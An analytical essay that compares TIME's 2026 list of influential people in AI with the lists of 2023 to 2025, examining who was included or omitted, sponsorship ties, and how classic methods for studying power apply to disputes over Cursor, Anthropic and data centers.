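Any influence Paris Hilton, the YouTuber Hank Green and the writer Andy Masley have on AI comes mainly through their audiences. Follower and view counts show only how many people could have heard them. Showing influence would require comparing those people with similar people who hadn't been listening, to see whether the audience then used AI differently, voted differently or put pressure on a company.

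Hilton is the easiest of the three to assess because her campaign against sexual deepfakes has a clearer goal than general commentary on AI. She is also the honoree critics of the list most often contrast with Liang Mong Song, co-chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Both could count as influential, but by different criteria.

Liang's influence depends on Chinese developers being unable to get enough chips elsewhere. Export controls mostly ensure this, but in December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. The more chips reach China in such ways, the less SMIC's output matters. Liang's influence also depends on SMIC having done better under him than it would have under someone else. It likely has, since he is one of the few engineers who have worked at a senior level on advanced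 chips at both TSMC and Samsung, but thousands of other people at SMIC deserve part of the credit.

Hilton's case requires that her campaign led a legislature or a company to change a rule, or to change it sooner. People must also obey the rule, and it must reduce the number of deepfakes or the harm they do.

The first step is hard to establish because Hilton is not the only public figure speaking out against sexual deepfakes. Ocasio-Cortez gave deepfakes of women and children as one of her reasons for the data center bill she introduced in June, so the subject already had an advocate in Congress. Good evidence would be a legislator who says Hilton changed their vote, or a bill that was stalled until Hilton took it up.

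The later steps are uncertain too. A rule for developers would not stop someone who runs an open-weight image model at home and has removed its safeguards. A law that bans sharing the images or makes websites take them down would probably do more, because it would apply even when nobody can trace the model.

Liang's influence is better established than Hilton's, because his factories' output visibly affects how many chips Chinese developers have. Hilton's influence could still be real, but it would change the terms on which people use AI rather than the amount of compute a country has, and no common unit exists for comparing the two. The law on deepfakes matters far more than SMIC's output to a woman who finds a fabricated video of herself online.

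## How the 2026 list differs from those of 2023, 2024 and 2025

TIME's AI list included celebrities before Paris Hilton joined it in 2026. The musician Grimes was on the first list, in September 2023, and the actor Scarlett Johansson was on the 2024 list. Earlier lists also included union leaders and members of Congress. Compared against those lists, several published claims about what is new in 2026 are wrong or only partly right.

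### Why TIME began the list

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and TIME published its first AI list nine months later. In a press release for the third edition, TIME (2025) said the list was originally meant to show that people, not machines, will determine AI's direction. Jacobs (2023), in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, called the first hundred "in many ways a map of the relationships and power centers" behind AI. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor who led that selection, wanted to include industry leaders, outsiders working on ethical questions, and innovators using AI on social problems.

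The editors collected hundreds of nominations that year and interviewed nearly everyone they chose. For the second edition, according to TIME (2024), they also consulted people on the first list to find "the best new additions". Jacobs used the same phrase in 2026, so the preference for new people is at least two years old.

| Edition | Main subjects of the editor's letter | People who had been on an earlier list |
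|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The people behind AI after ChatGPT | None |
| 2024 | The power of a few technology giants; safety | 9 |
| 2025 | The contest for researchers; spending on AI | 16 |
| 2026 | Public conflict over AI | At least 14 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from TIME's letters. Comparing the 2023 and 2024 lists name by name also gives nine for 2024. The 2026 figure comes from a similar comparison and is a minimum.

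The letters closely reflect current news. In 2024 Jacobs wrote about OpenAI's board firing Altman and about start-ups that depended on large companies for money and compute. TIME (2025) compared leading researchers to basketball stars and noted that investment in computer equipment was growing nearly four times as fast as the economy.

### What kinds of jobs the honorees have

The table below covers only the Leaders and Innovators, about half of each list. It counts each person once, under the job TIME gives them, and counts a joint entry as two or three people.

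AI developers include large companies with other businesses, such as Google, Microsoft and IBM. The second row has people whose company or division mainly sells chips or computing, even if it also trains models, as Huawei does. The arts row has artists, writers, performers and filmmakers, but not executives of music or video software companies. Most of the people in the last row invest in AI or apply it in a particular field.

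| Leaders and Innovators | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 13 | 12 | 11 | 16 |
| Chips and data centers | 2 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Universities | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Government | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Advocacy and labor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arts | 9 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 23 | 16 | 25 | 22 |
| Total | 48 | 40 | 48 | 51 |

Some classifications are debatable. For example, the Saudi company Humain both builds data centers and trains models, and its chief executive is in the second row for 2025. Moving two or three people in any year would not change the main result, that suppliers of chips and computing went from 4% to 18% of the Leaders and Innovators.

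The State of AI is therefore right that the list now has many more people who own physical things, but the largest increase came in 2024. TIME listed none of the 25 Leaders from 2023 with a university job, although the site describes them as mostly laboratory founders and academics. Twelve worked for AI developers, and most of the others were investors or ran other technology companies.

Вильтовский draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the 2026 list. Because Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank are missing, he thinks TIME's emphasis has moved from suppliers of computing power to people who develop applications and build ecosystems. The count doesn't support this, because TIME chose more suppliers than the year before, even though it left out these two very famous suppliers of chips and money.

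TIME has chosen far fewer artists and writers since the first year. In 2023, they made up nine of the 23 Innovators, including the science fiction writer Ted Chiang and the filmmaker Lilly Wachowski. In 2026, the only two were Ben Affleck and Coerte Voorhees. TIME may have chosen so many in 2023 because text and image generators were new to most people then, and artists were among the first to use them or object to them.

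### Officials, academics and union leaders

The Leaders and Innovators include few officials and no campaigners because TIME mostly puts them among the Shapers. Counting all 100 people on each of the 2023 and 2024 lists gives a better idea of how many officials and campaigners those lists included.

| All four categories | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 23 | 23 |
| Chips and data centers | 2 | 6 |
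| Universities | 13 | 5 |
| Government | 7 | 18 |
| Advocacy and labor | 6 | 6 |
| Arts | 10 | 4 |
| Everyone else | 39 | 38 |

"Government" includes legislators, regulators, state investment funds and the United Nations. "Advocacy and labor" covers unions, activists and campaign groups. Think tanks and research nonprofits such as METR are in the last row.

The number of officials more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, to 18. Four of them worked for or advised the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had recently set up. Other governments were also investing heavily by then, and TIME included the head of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates.

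The drop in the number of academics is partly due to the job titles TIME uses. Ethan Mollick and Ben Zhao are professors, but in 2024 TIME listed Mollick as an author and Zhao as the inventor of Nightshade, a tool that helps artists protect their images from AI training. Fei-Fei Li was listed as a Stanford professor in 2023, but by 2025 her title also mentioned her company, World Labs. Counting by title can therefore make universities seem to lose influence when someone has only added a second job.

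TIME's list included critics with institutions behind them before 2026, although The State of AI calls this new and gives Bernie Sanders, Liz Shuler and *The New York Times* as examples. The 2024 list had Lina Khan, who headed the Federal Trade Commission; Meredith Stiehm, president of the Writers Guild of America West, whose members had struck over AI the year before; and Becky Pringle, president of the National Education Association, the largest union in the country. In 2025, TIME counted Pope Leo XIV among the voices warning about AI, and the Catholic Church is at least as large as any institution led by a critic on the 2026 list.

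Shuler is at least the sixth union leader or organizer to appear on the list. Three of the others came from unions of content moderators in Africa, who review disturbing material for technology companies. Earlier lists also included institutional critics, though those of 2026 may be more openly hostile to the industry.

### Who stays, who returns and who is new

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have been on all four lists. Few others could have been, because only seven other people were on both the 2023 and 2024 lists: Demis Hassabis, Jensen Huang, Mustafa Suleyman, Ilya Sutskever, Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the safety researcher Jan Leike. Huang was on the first three lists but is not on the 2026 list. Sutskever is on the 2026 list as a Thinker, which gives him at least three appearances.

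Amodei was a Leader in 2023, a Shaper in 2024 and a Leader again in 2025 and 2026, though his job stayed the same. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024) has only 15 Leaders, down from 25 in 2023, so the editors seem to have used the category more narrowly.

Eight of the 51 Leaders and Innovators in 2026 had been on the list before. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk were all on it in 2025. The other five returned after a gap:

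- Greg Brockman, Daniela Amodei and Lila Ibrahim, from the 2023 list
- Liang Rubo of ByteDance and Andrew Feldman of Cerebras, from the 2024 list

Beth Barnes, listed as a Thinker in 2024, was not on the 2025 list but returned in 2026. Yann LeCun and Jack Clark were on the 2023 list but not the 2024 one. LeCun's position has changed most, since he was chief AI scientist at Meta in 2023 and now has his own company. Mira Murati was still OpenAI's chief technology officer when TIME listed her in 2024.

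Musk and Fei-Fei Li were on the 2023 list, missed the 2024 list and returned in 2025.

The other 43 Leaders and Innovators were not on the 2023 or 2024 lists or among the Leaders and Innovators of 2025. Some are also new to the public. Peter Steinberger, for example, released OpenClaw nine months before TIME chose him. Others, like Larry Ellison and Jeff Bezos, have been powerful for decades. Ellison's inclusion is easy to explain by Oracle's recent spending on data centers, so a first appearance can mean that someone's business has changed rather than that the person is newly important.

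### Familiar subjects, different people

Many of the new people do much the same work as someone on an earlier list, often at the same company. The years in the table are when the earlier person was on the list.

| Company or line of work | Earlier honorees | 2026 honorees |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang (2023, 2024, 2025) | Josh Parker |
| Huawei | Ren Zhengfei (2025) | He Tingbo |
| Amazon | Andy Jassy (2025) | Matt Garman |
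| Chip foundries | C.C. Wei of TSMC (2024, 2025) | Liang Mong Song of SMIC |
| Chinese open-weight models | Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek (2025) | Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, Zhang Peng of Zhipu |
| Chinese robots | Wang Xingxing of Unitree (2025) | Deng Taihua of AgiBot |
| Human work for training AI | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI (2023), Edwin Chen of Surge AI (2025) | Brendan Foody of Mercor |
| Actors who make films with AI | Natasha Lyonne (2025) | Ben Affleck |

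TIME did this in earlier years too. Piotr Dabkowski, a co-founder of the voice company ElevenLabs, was on the 2024 list, and his co-founder, Mati Staniszewski, was on the 2025 list. The editors seem to decide that a subject belongs on the list and then look for someone who hasn't represented it before. That would fit Jacobs's account of choosing people who represent the year's trends. It would also explain why most of the names change every year while the subjects change slowly.

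The substitutes are not always equivalent. He Tingbo may be a better choice than Ren for a list about AI, because she leads Huawei's chip development. Parker has much less power at Nvidia than Huang.

Executives of companies with business ties to TIME also appear on the earlier lists. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, owned TIME with his wife Lynne when the list began. Salesforce had one executive on each of the first three lists (Clara Shih, Silvio Savarese and Adam Evans) but has none among the 2026 Leaders and Innovators. Cognizant and Qualcomm were two of the four corporate partners for TIME's 2025 dinner, and the heads of both companies were among that year's Leaders.

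This is not evidence that anyone bought a place. All three companies are large and sell AI products, and a sponsor may sign up because its chief executive is already on the list. TIME has disclosed some of its ties, including the Benioffs' AI investments in 2023. In 2024, when Cari Tuna of the foundation Open Philanthropy was a Leader, TIME said that two of its reporters had come to the magazine through a fellowship program funded mainly by the foundation. These disclosures help, but they can't show how the editors would have chosen without the ties.

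### How many honorees are Chinese?

The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, in a report on 凤凰网, counts 11 ethnic Chinese honorees in 2026, down from 13 in 2025. It says that all but Liang Rubo and Fei-Fei Li are new. This seems right, since none of the other nine was on the 2023 or 2024 list, or was a Leader or Innovator in 2025.

The total of 11 is less reliable because Zhidongxi does not say how it decided whom to count. The count includes Li, who has spent her career in the United States, so it cannot be limited to people who work in China. It leaves out Alfred Lin of Sequoia, who was born in Taiwan, and Hock Tan of Broadcom, who comes from an ethnic Chinese family in Malaysia. But Zhidongxi includes Jensen Huang, who was also born in Taiwan and runs an American company, among the people who dropped off the list after 2025, so by the same standard it should count Lin in 2026.

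Including Lin and Tan would bring the total to at least 13, the same as Zhidongxi's figure for 2025. The 2025 figure might also rise if the same rule were applied to both years, so the fall from 13 to 11 is weak evidence of a real decline.

A count by employer is easier to check and gives a different result. Among the Leaders and Innovators, two people worked at companies or government bodies from China in 2023, three in 2024, four in 2025 and nine in 2026. The nine include Xiao Hong of Manus, which began in China and later moved to Singapore, but the other eight are still twice the 2025 total.

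Chinese companies have become much more prominent on the list, although a Chinese outlet reported a decline. Most of the growth came from chips, robots, cars and open-weight models. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* includes one language-model developer from China among its Leaders and Innovators, Liang Wenfeng. The 2026 page includes four: Liang Rubo, Eddie Wu, Yang Zhilin and Zhang Peng.

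### Who left after 2025

Only three of the 24 Leaders of 2025 are Leaders again in 2026: Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk. None of the 24 Innovators of 2025 is a Leader or Innovator in 2026. Leaving the list is therefore normal, and a company's success does not guarantee its chief executive a place.

Mark Zuckerberg joined the list in 2024 and was central to the 2025 edition. Jacobs wrote that year about the nine-figure pay that technology companies, including Meta, were reportedly offering to attract researchers, and two of Zuckerberg's recruits, Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman, were on the list with him. Zuckerberg is not on the 2026 list, and he features most prominently in its profiles in LeCun's story of the phone call about leaving Meta.

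Liang Wenfeng was on the list only in 2025, the year DeepSeek's cheap and capable models became famous outside China. Ren Zhengfei also appeared only once. TIME replaced C.C. Wei of TSMC, who had been on the list twice, with Liang Mong Song of SMIC, the foundry that limits Chinese developers. TSMC supplies most other developers.

### The dispute over Jensen Huang and Lisa Su

Tom's Hardware calls the absence of Nvidia's Huang and AMD's Lisa Su inexplicable. Nvidia had just reported some of the largest quarterly earnings of any American company ever. The site points out that the list does include Nvidia's memory supplier Micron, two companies that rent out Nvidia's processors, several rivals, and Chinese executives who are trying to replace its chips.

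Huang was on all three earlier lists. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) lists him among the Leaders, though a copy in the Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper, leaves him out.

The complaint about Su is weaker. She was not on the 2023 list, was an Innovator in 2024, and was neither a Leader nor an Innovator in 2025. AMD also sells far fewer AI processors than Nvidia. TIME could reasonably have thought that Feldman or Tan had a more interesting year.

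TIME generally seems to prefer new names, since 43 of the 51 Leaders and Innovators in 2026 are new. Its exceptions are mostly Leaders, the category Huang was in every time. Seven of the 26 Leaders had been on the list before, compared with one of the 25 Innovators. A preference for new names might explain why TIME dropped Huang, but not why it kept Altman and Amodei, who had been on the list just as often. TIME also brought back Feldman, whose company is a much smaller competitor of Nvidia.

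Another possibility is that TIME had honored Huang too recently. In December 2025 it named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year, and one cover showed eight of them, including Huang, Su and Zuckerberg, according to the German broadcaster DW. But the same cover also showed Musk, Altman, Amodei and Fei-Fei Li, who all made the AI list eight months later.

People on TIME's general list of the 100 most influential people could also be on the AI list. Dario and Daniela Amodei were on the general list, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sundar Pichai, MrBeast, Sarah Friar, Dario Amodei, Neal Mohan* (2026), and TIME put both on the AI list in August. Wei's place on the general list, in TIME's *Pioneers* (2026), therefore does not by itself explain why he was left off the AI list either.

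No simple rule fits all these cases, so the editors probably judged each person separately. They may have thought that readers had heard enough about Huang, or that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had more dramatic years. Those are reasonable grounds for editing a magazine, but they are hard to defend as a judgment about influence, because Huang decides which chips most AI developers can buy and helps finance some of the companies that buy them.

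### The dispute over Elon Musk and Scarlett Johansson in 2024

TweakTown's *TIME's most 100 influential people in AI list doesn't include Elon Musk* made a similar complaint about the 2024 list, which included Scarlett Johansson and the YouTuber Marques Brownlee but not Musk. It argued that Musk had the world's largest cluster of AI processors, millions of cars that collect video, and a social network full of training data. It blamed his omission on TIME's dislike of his support for Donald Trump.

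The article also says that Altman and Zuckerberg were missing, but both were among the 2024 Leaders. Its author may have confused the list with the magazine's cover, which the article describes and which did not include them.

TweakTown had a good case that Musk belonged on the 2024 list, but its political explanation for his absence does not fit the other years. TIME put him back on the list in 2025, after he had helped Trump win and had worked in the administration, and kept him in 2026. His absence in 2024 was also not unusual, since only five of the 25 Leaders from 2023 appeared anywhere on the 2024 list. Brockman, Daniela Amodei and Ibrahim were also left off.

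The objection to Johansson's inclusion is weaker than it looks. She had turned down OpenAI's request to provide a voice for ChatGPT, and in May 2024 she complained that one of its voices sounded very much like hers. OpenAI denied imitating her but withdrew the voice. Few people outside an AI company have changed a major product so quickly, so she arguably had a stronger claim to a place on the list than several of the executives on it.

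Tom's Hardware made the same kind of comparison in 2026 when it contrasted Affleck and Hilton, who made the list, with Huang and Su, who did not. Leaving out an executive and including a celebrity each need a separate argument, even if they fit easily in one headline. Musk's computing power did not make Johansson's complaint less effective, and leaving Hilton off the 2026 list would not have guaranteed Huang a place.

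## How far the list shows where influence over AI lies

People who complain about missing names assume that TIME is trying to measure influence, but the magazine has not described the list's purpose consistently. According to The Express Tribune, it presents the 2026 honorees as the hundred people with the greatest influence on AI's development and direction. Two years earlier, TIME (2024) gave a more modest purpose, "to put leaders like Pichai and Whittaker in dialogue". Sundar Pichai runs Google, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, is one of Google's critics.

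A list made to start a conversation can still be evidence about power. To use it that way, a reader has to accept three premises:

1. The people on the list are influential.
2. The mix of people reflects how influence over AI is spread, so that a group with many places has more of it than a group with few.
3. When the mix changes from one year to the next, influence has changed, and not only the editors' taste.

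These can fail separately. Everyone on the list could be influential even if TIME had left out a hundred people with more power.

### How researchers look for powerful people

Social scientists have argued since the 1950s about how to find out who is powerful, mostly by studying American cities.

The sociologist Floyd Hunter studied who held power in Atlanta by asking people, an approach researchers call the reputational method. For *Community Power Structure* (1953), he collected more than 175 names of prominent people in the city and had 14 judges who knew it pick the top 40. He then interviewed most of the 40 and asked whom they would choose to decide on a major project. They kept naming the same people, many of them businessmen, and Hunter concluded that a small group largely set the city's policy.

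Another way to find who has influence is to look at who holds the important posts, as C. Wright Mills did for the United States in *The Power Elite* (1956). For AI, a researcher would list the heads of the largest developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, and the officials and judges who can overrule them. Anyone can check such a list, but a title doesn't show how much its holder can do. For example, Arvind Raman heads CAISI but can't make a developer hand over a model.

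Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, proposed a test for evidence of power in use in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958). The researcher names a definite group that supposedly rules, gathers a fair sample of important decisions on which that group disagreed with others, and checks whether it regularly got its way. For *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl traced decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. Different people prevailed in each area, and few besides the mayor had influence in more than one.

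Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this approach misses issues that never come to a decision. People also have power if they can keep a subject off the agenda. One of their examples is a professor who resolves to attack a university policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. The minutes would show no conflict and no winner. House leaders can similarly block a bill by not scheduling a vote. This may have happened to the AI bills that committees in Congress approved over the summer, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September, although some may simply have lacked support.

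The choice of method affects the answer. The sociologist John Walton compared dozens of these community studies in 1966 and found that researchers who asked about reputations tended to identify a small elite, while those who traced decisions tended to conclude that power was more widely spread.

### What TIME's method misses

TIME's process is closest to Hunter's because its editors asked experts and industry leaders for recommendations. For the 2025 list, TIME mentioned "dozens of expert sources". Hunter reported how many judges he had and what he asked them, but TIME has not done so for 2026.

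Unlike Hunter, the editors were also looking for people who represent the year's trends. Gizmodo's *Guess Who Didn't Make TIME's Top 100 People in AI List?* quotes Jacobs, the editor-in-chief, as saying that those on the list have the most influence "in our opinion". In April, Jacobs said of the general TIME100 that "there is no single metric that defines influence" (UNB, 2026). That is true, but if the editors use several measures and never state how much each one counts, nobody can show that they made a mistake.

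Asking well-placed people for names leads to some predictable errors. They mostly know other well-placed people, and an investor or executive may have a business reason to recommend a partner. Fame in one field can also be mistaken for influence in another. Ben Affleck founded InterPositive, which helps filmmakers build AI tools for post-production, and Netflix bought it this year for a reported $587 million. That may be enough to earn him a place, but an unknown founder of an identical company would probably have found it harder to get the editors' attention.

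The political scientist Nelson Polsby, a student of Dahl's, pointed out that asking who runs a city assumes that somebody does. TIME likewise names 100 influential people every year, whether 20 or 2,000 people mattered that year.

The State of AI adds that people become visible well after they do the work, so the process probably can't identify whoever will matter most in 2027. This is a good objection when it comes to research. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT brought it to the general public's attention. The delay is probably getting longer for people inside the leading companies, which now keep many of their methods secret.

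The delay can be short for products, as it was for Peter Steinberger and OpenClaw. So the list probably identifies people who launched products last winter more reliably than people who invented techniques that next year's models will use.

### Testing the three premises

Most people on the list probably have some influence. Nearly all the Leaders hold posts that give them authority over money, models, chips or data centers, and there is often public evidence that they use it. Influence is less certain for honorees who rely on persuasion, such as Paris Hilton, and for people like the filmmaker Coerte Voorhees, who may represent a trend without having caused it.

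Absence from the list is much weaker evidence about a person's influence than presence on it. None of the chief executives of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta is a Leader or an Innovator, although their companies spend enormous sums on AI infrastructure. A researcher who ranked people by the jobs they hold would have put all four near the top.

The mix of people is hard to interpret because the format partly determines it. TIME's four categories are almost equal in size. Influence is very unlikely to be divided so evenly, so the editors presumably aimed to put about a quarter of the list in each category. If legislators gained a lot of power over AI next year, they would probably compete for the same 25 or so places in the Shapers category.

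Counting names also gives everyone equal weight. Matt Garman of Amazon Web Services counts once, and so does Danielle Boyer, whose charity, The STEAM Connection, teaches robotics to Indigenous students. But two founders like Boyer don't have twice Garman's influence over AI.

TIME's editors prefer new names, so most of the turnover on the list would happen even if nobody's influence changed. Jensen Huang dropped off in 2026, although Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year to $96.2 billion. Particle News' *TIME Unveils 2025 TIME100 AI, Naming 100 People Shaping Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was therefore wrong to infer "rapid turnover in who holds influence across AI" from the small number of repeat honorees in 2025.

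A change in a group's share of the list is a more believable sign of a change in its influence when other evidence supports it. Suppliers of chips and computing have taken a growing share of the places since 2023, and spending on data centers has grown greatly over the same period. But that spending is good evidence of the suppliers' importance even without the list.

### Women, foreigners and academics

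Another objection is that the list favors men, North Americans and people outside universities. Readers can partly check this from the names and job titles of the 51 Leaders and Innovators.

Eleven of the 51 are women, or 22%. In 2023, Daily Tribune counted 41 women and nonbinary people among the whole hundred. To match that, 30 of the 49 Shapers and Thinkers, or 61%, would have to be women or nonbinary. That is possible, but it would be nearly three times the share among the other 51, so the share of women has probably fallen.

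Women make up 22% of the list. That may be high for a group consisting largely of chief executives and founders, since women ran about 11% of Fortune 500 companies in 2025, so the figure doesn't prove that the editors overlooked women. But a list that favors people in top posts will reflect whatever kept women out of those posts, and the editors chose how much weight to give such posts.

The table counts the same 51 people by where their company or institution is based. The Chinese figure again includes Xiao Hong of Manus.

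| Base of the organization | Leaders and Innovators |
|---|---|
| United States or Canada | 31 |
| China | 9 |
| India | 2 |
| Other countries | 5 |
| Hard to place | 4 |

Lila Ibrahim is one of the four who are hard to place geographically, since she works for an American-owned laboratory in London. None of the 51 works for a Latin American organization.

North America's share is therefore at least 61%, which may not be far from its share of the power to build AI. In April, TIME published a separate list of the ten most influential AI companies, which TechNode's *ByteDance, Zhipu AI and Alibaba named to TIME's top 10* (2026) reproduces. Six of the ten are American, counting Hugging Face, which has French founders. The agreement is weak support because TIME made both lists, but most of the largest developers and cloud providers are in the United States. The bias matters more for readers interested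 in how people use AI, since hundreds of millions of users live in countries with nobody among the 51.

Only one of the 51, Anima Anandkumar of Caltech, is listed with a university post. TIME also chose Max Tegmark of MIT (TIME, *Max Tegmark*, 2026) and Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford (TIME, *Sanmi Koyejo*, 2026). Job titles understate the number of academics here too, since Suchi Saria is also a professor at Johns Hopkins.

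Universities may have lost real influence as well as places on the list, because few can afford to train a frontier model. But they still produce methods that developers use. In 2023, for example, Stanford researchers introduced direct preference optimization, a common way to adjust a model to people's preferences.

University ties are also more common than university jobs. Princeton University's *TIME magazine's TIME100 Artificial Intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023) lists six of the 100 people on the first list, two who were then at Princeton and four alumni, including Dario Amodei. That could reflect talent, good connections or both, and an editor who asks well-connected people for names will find it hard to tell which.

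So the objection is right about who is on the list. But showing that TIME was unfair would require a measure of influence that doesn't depend on the posts people hold or their reputations.

### What a list of individuals leaves out

Naming individuals can give them credit for what an organization does. If Garman left Amazon Web Services tomorrow, his successor would almost certainly keep renting computers to OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of his influence therefore comes from his job. Elon Musk's influence depends more on him personally, since it is hard to imagine another chief executive of SpaceX merging it with an AI company and then buying Cursor.

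TIME's list of companies fills some of the gaps in its list of people. Three of its ten companies, Meta, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, have no one among the 2026 Leaders and Innovators. A reader who used only the list of people could easily underestimate Hugging Face, where developers worldwide get their open-weight models.

Neither list includes large groups. Few of the AI company employees who signed the July letter on pacing could change their employer's plans alone, but a company would struggle to replace them all. TIME has honored groups elsewhere, choosing "You" as its Person of the Year in 2006 and "The Protester" in 2011. It chose to limit TIME100 AI to named individuals, which suits a magazine that wants people to interview and invite to dinner.

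### Sponsors and events

Deloitte is the premier sponsor of the 2026 list, and Booking.com and Cognizant are signature partners, according to The State of AI. The heads of Deloitte Consulting, Booking Holdings and Cognizant were among the speakers announced for the September 14 dinner in San Francisco, which TIME lists in its events calendar as "Leaders Shaping the Future of AI". TIME had already held AI events in Davos, Cannes, New York and San Francisco this year, and it plans a TIME100 AI Leadership Forum in Washington in 2027.

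Companies have paid for such dinners since the list began. TIME's *Celebrating top women working on artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that Meta presented one for more than 60 guests in October 2023. TIME also named two companies that paid for the 2024 dinner.

| Year | Sponsors |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Meta, for a dinner honoring women in AI |
| 2024 | Cognizant and Northern Data Group |
| 2025 | PepsiCo, Cognizant, General Catalyst and Qualcomm |
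| 2026 | Deloitte, Booking.com and Cognizant |

No evidence has emerged that any sponsor influenced whom TIME chose, and the list gives a small reason to doubt that one did. Cognizant sponsored the list again in 2026, but its chief executive, a Leader in 2025, is not among the 2026 Leaders or Innovators. Neither is anyone from Deloitte or Booking.com.

Some honorees have business ties to TIME. According to TIME (2026), Nigel Vaz, one of the Leaders, spoke at a TIME100 AI Leadership Forum in New York that his company, Publicis Sapient, sponsored. Jacobs (2025) wrote that partnerships with companies like OpenAI had helped make TIME one of the most cited sources on platforms like ChatGPT, and that TIME had launched AI audio briefings with the data company Scale AI. OpenAI's three leaders come first on the 2026 page, but they would be near the top of almost any list of influential people in AI,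 so the partnership isn't needed to explain their position.

The business could still affect the list without a sponsor asking TIME to include anyone. Companies pay for these events partly to meet the guests, which makes a list of executives and celebrities worth more to TIME than a list of content moderators or county officials. New honorees every year also bring new guests. The State of AI says the list "is what fills the room", and argues that this matters even if nobody does anything improper.

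That incentive and the practice of asking industry leaders for recommendations would both favor visible, well-connected people, so nobody can separate the two effects by looking at the names. TIME could help by saying whether its sponsorship sales staff see the list before the editors finish it.

### Who decided three events of autumn 2026

Dahl's approach is to look at who got their way in actual disputes, which provides a check that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. Three disputes are too few to show how often TIME's honorees prevail, and a different three might make them look more or less influential.

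The main actors in the dispute over Cursor were on the list. OpenAI's leaders decided to cut off Cursor's supply of models, then reversed the decision in a deal with SpaceX, and no legislator or regulator had to agree. Altman, Brockman and Musk are all listed as Leaders. Michael Truell is an honoree too, but by then Cursor belonged to Musk. The list does not show which honoree will win when two of them disagree.

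In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Dario Amodei kept his contractual limits on the use of Claude, but a divided appeals court upheld the decision by Pete Hegseth's department to exclude the company. Although TIME had good reason to choose Amodei, since the clash was one of the year's main stories, its Leaders and Innovators categories include neither Hegseth nor any of the judges who decided the case.

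Voters decided the third dispute on November 3, when dozens of local measures to restrict data centers were on the ballot and opponents of the centers won almost everywhere. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states, while Giella counted 47. The totals probably differ because the measures took many forms. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents worried about utility bills, water and air pollution.

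The votes followed earlier signs of opposition to data centers. In a letter for an earlier TIME cover, Jacobs (2026) cited a count of 4,000 data centers in the United States, with nearly 3,000 more on the way, and wrote that fears about them had already begun to affect elections in Georgia and Virginia. TIME's editors therefore knew about the movement when they made the list. They could include Bernie Sanders on it, but the local measures didn't depend on his bill.

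Some of the richest people on the list were on the other side. Larry Ellison, Garman and other suppliers need sites for their data centers, but money did not get the industry the result it wanted. If asked in the summer who would decide where data centers go, industry leaders would probably have named executives, governors and perhaps utility regulators, and few would have mentioned the voters of a small town.

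Bachrach and Baratz would also ask how the issue reached the ballot. In Virginia and elsewhere, local officials have signed nondisclosure agreements with data center developers, so residents sometimes learned about a project only after much of the planning was over. While the agreement lasted, there was no public dispute. The people who collected signatures or persuaded a council to hold a vote made the project a public issue before anyone cast a ballot. Most of them are unknown outside their county.

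Local voters' power is limited in ways that the suppliers' is not. A local vote binds only one town or county, so a company that loses there can apply in another or build abroad. Voters can block a data center near their homes, but they have no say over which models a company trains in the data centers it does build.
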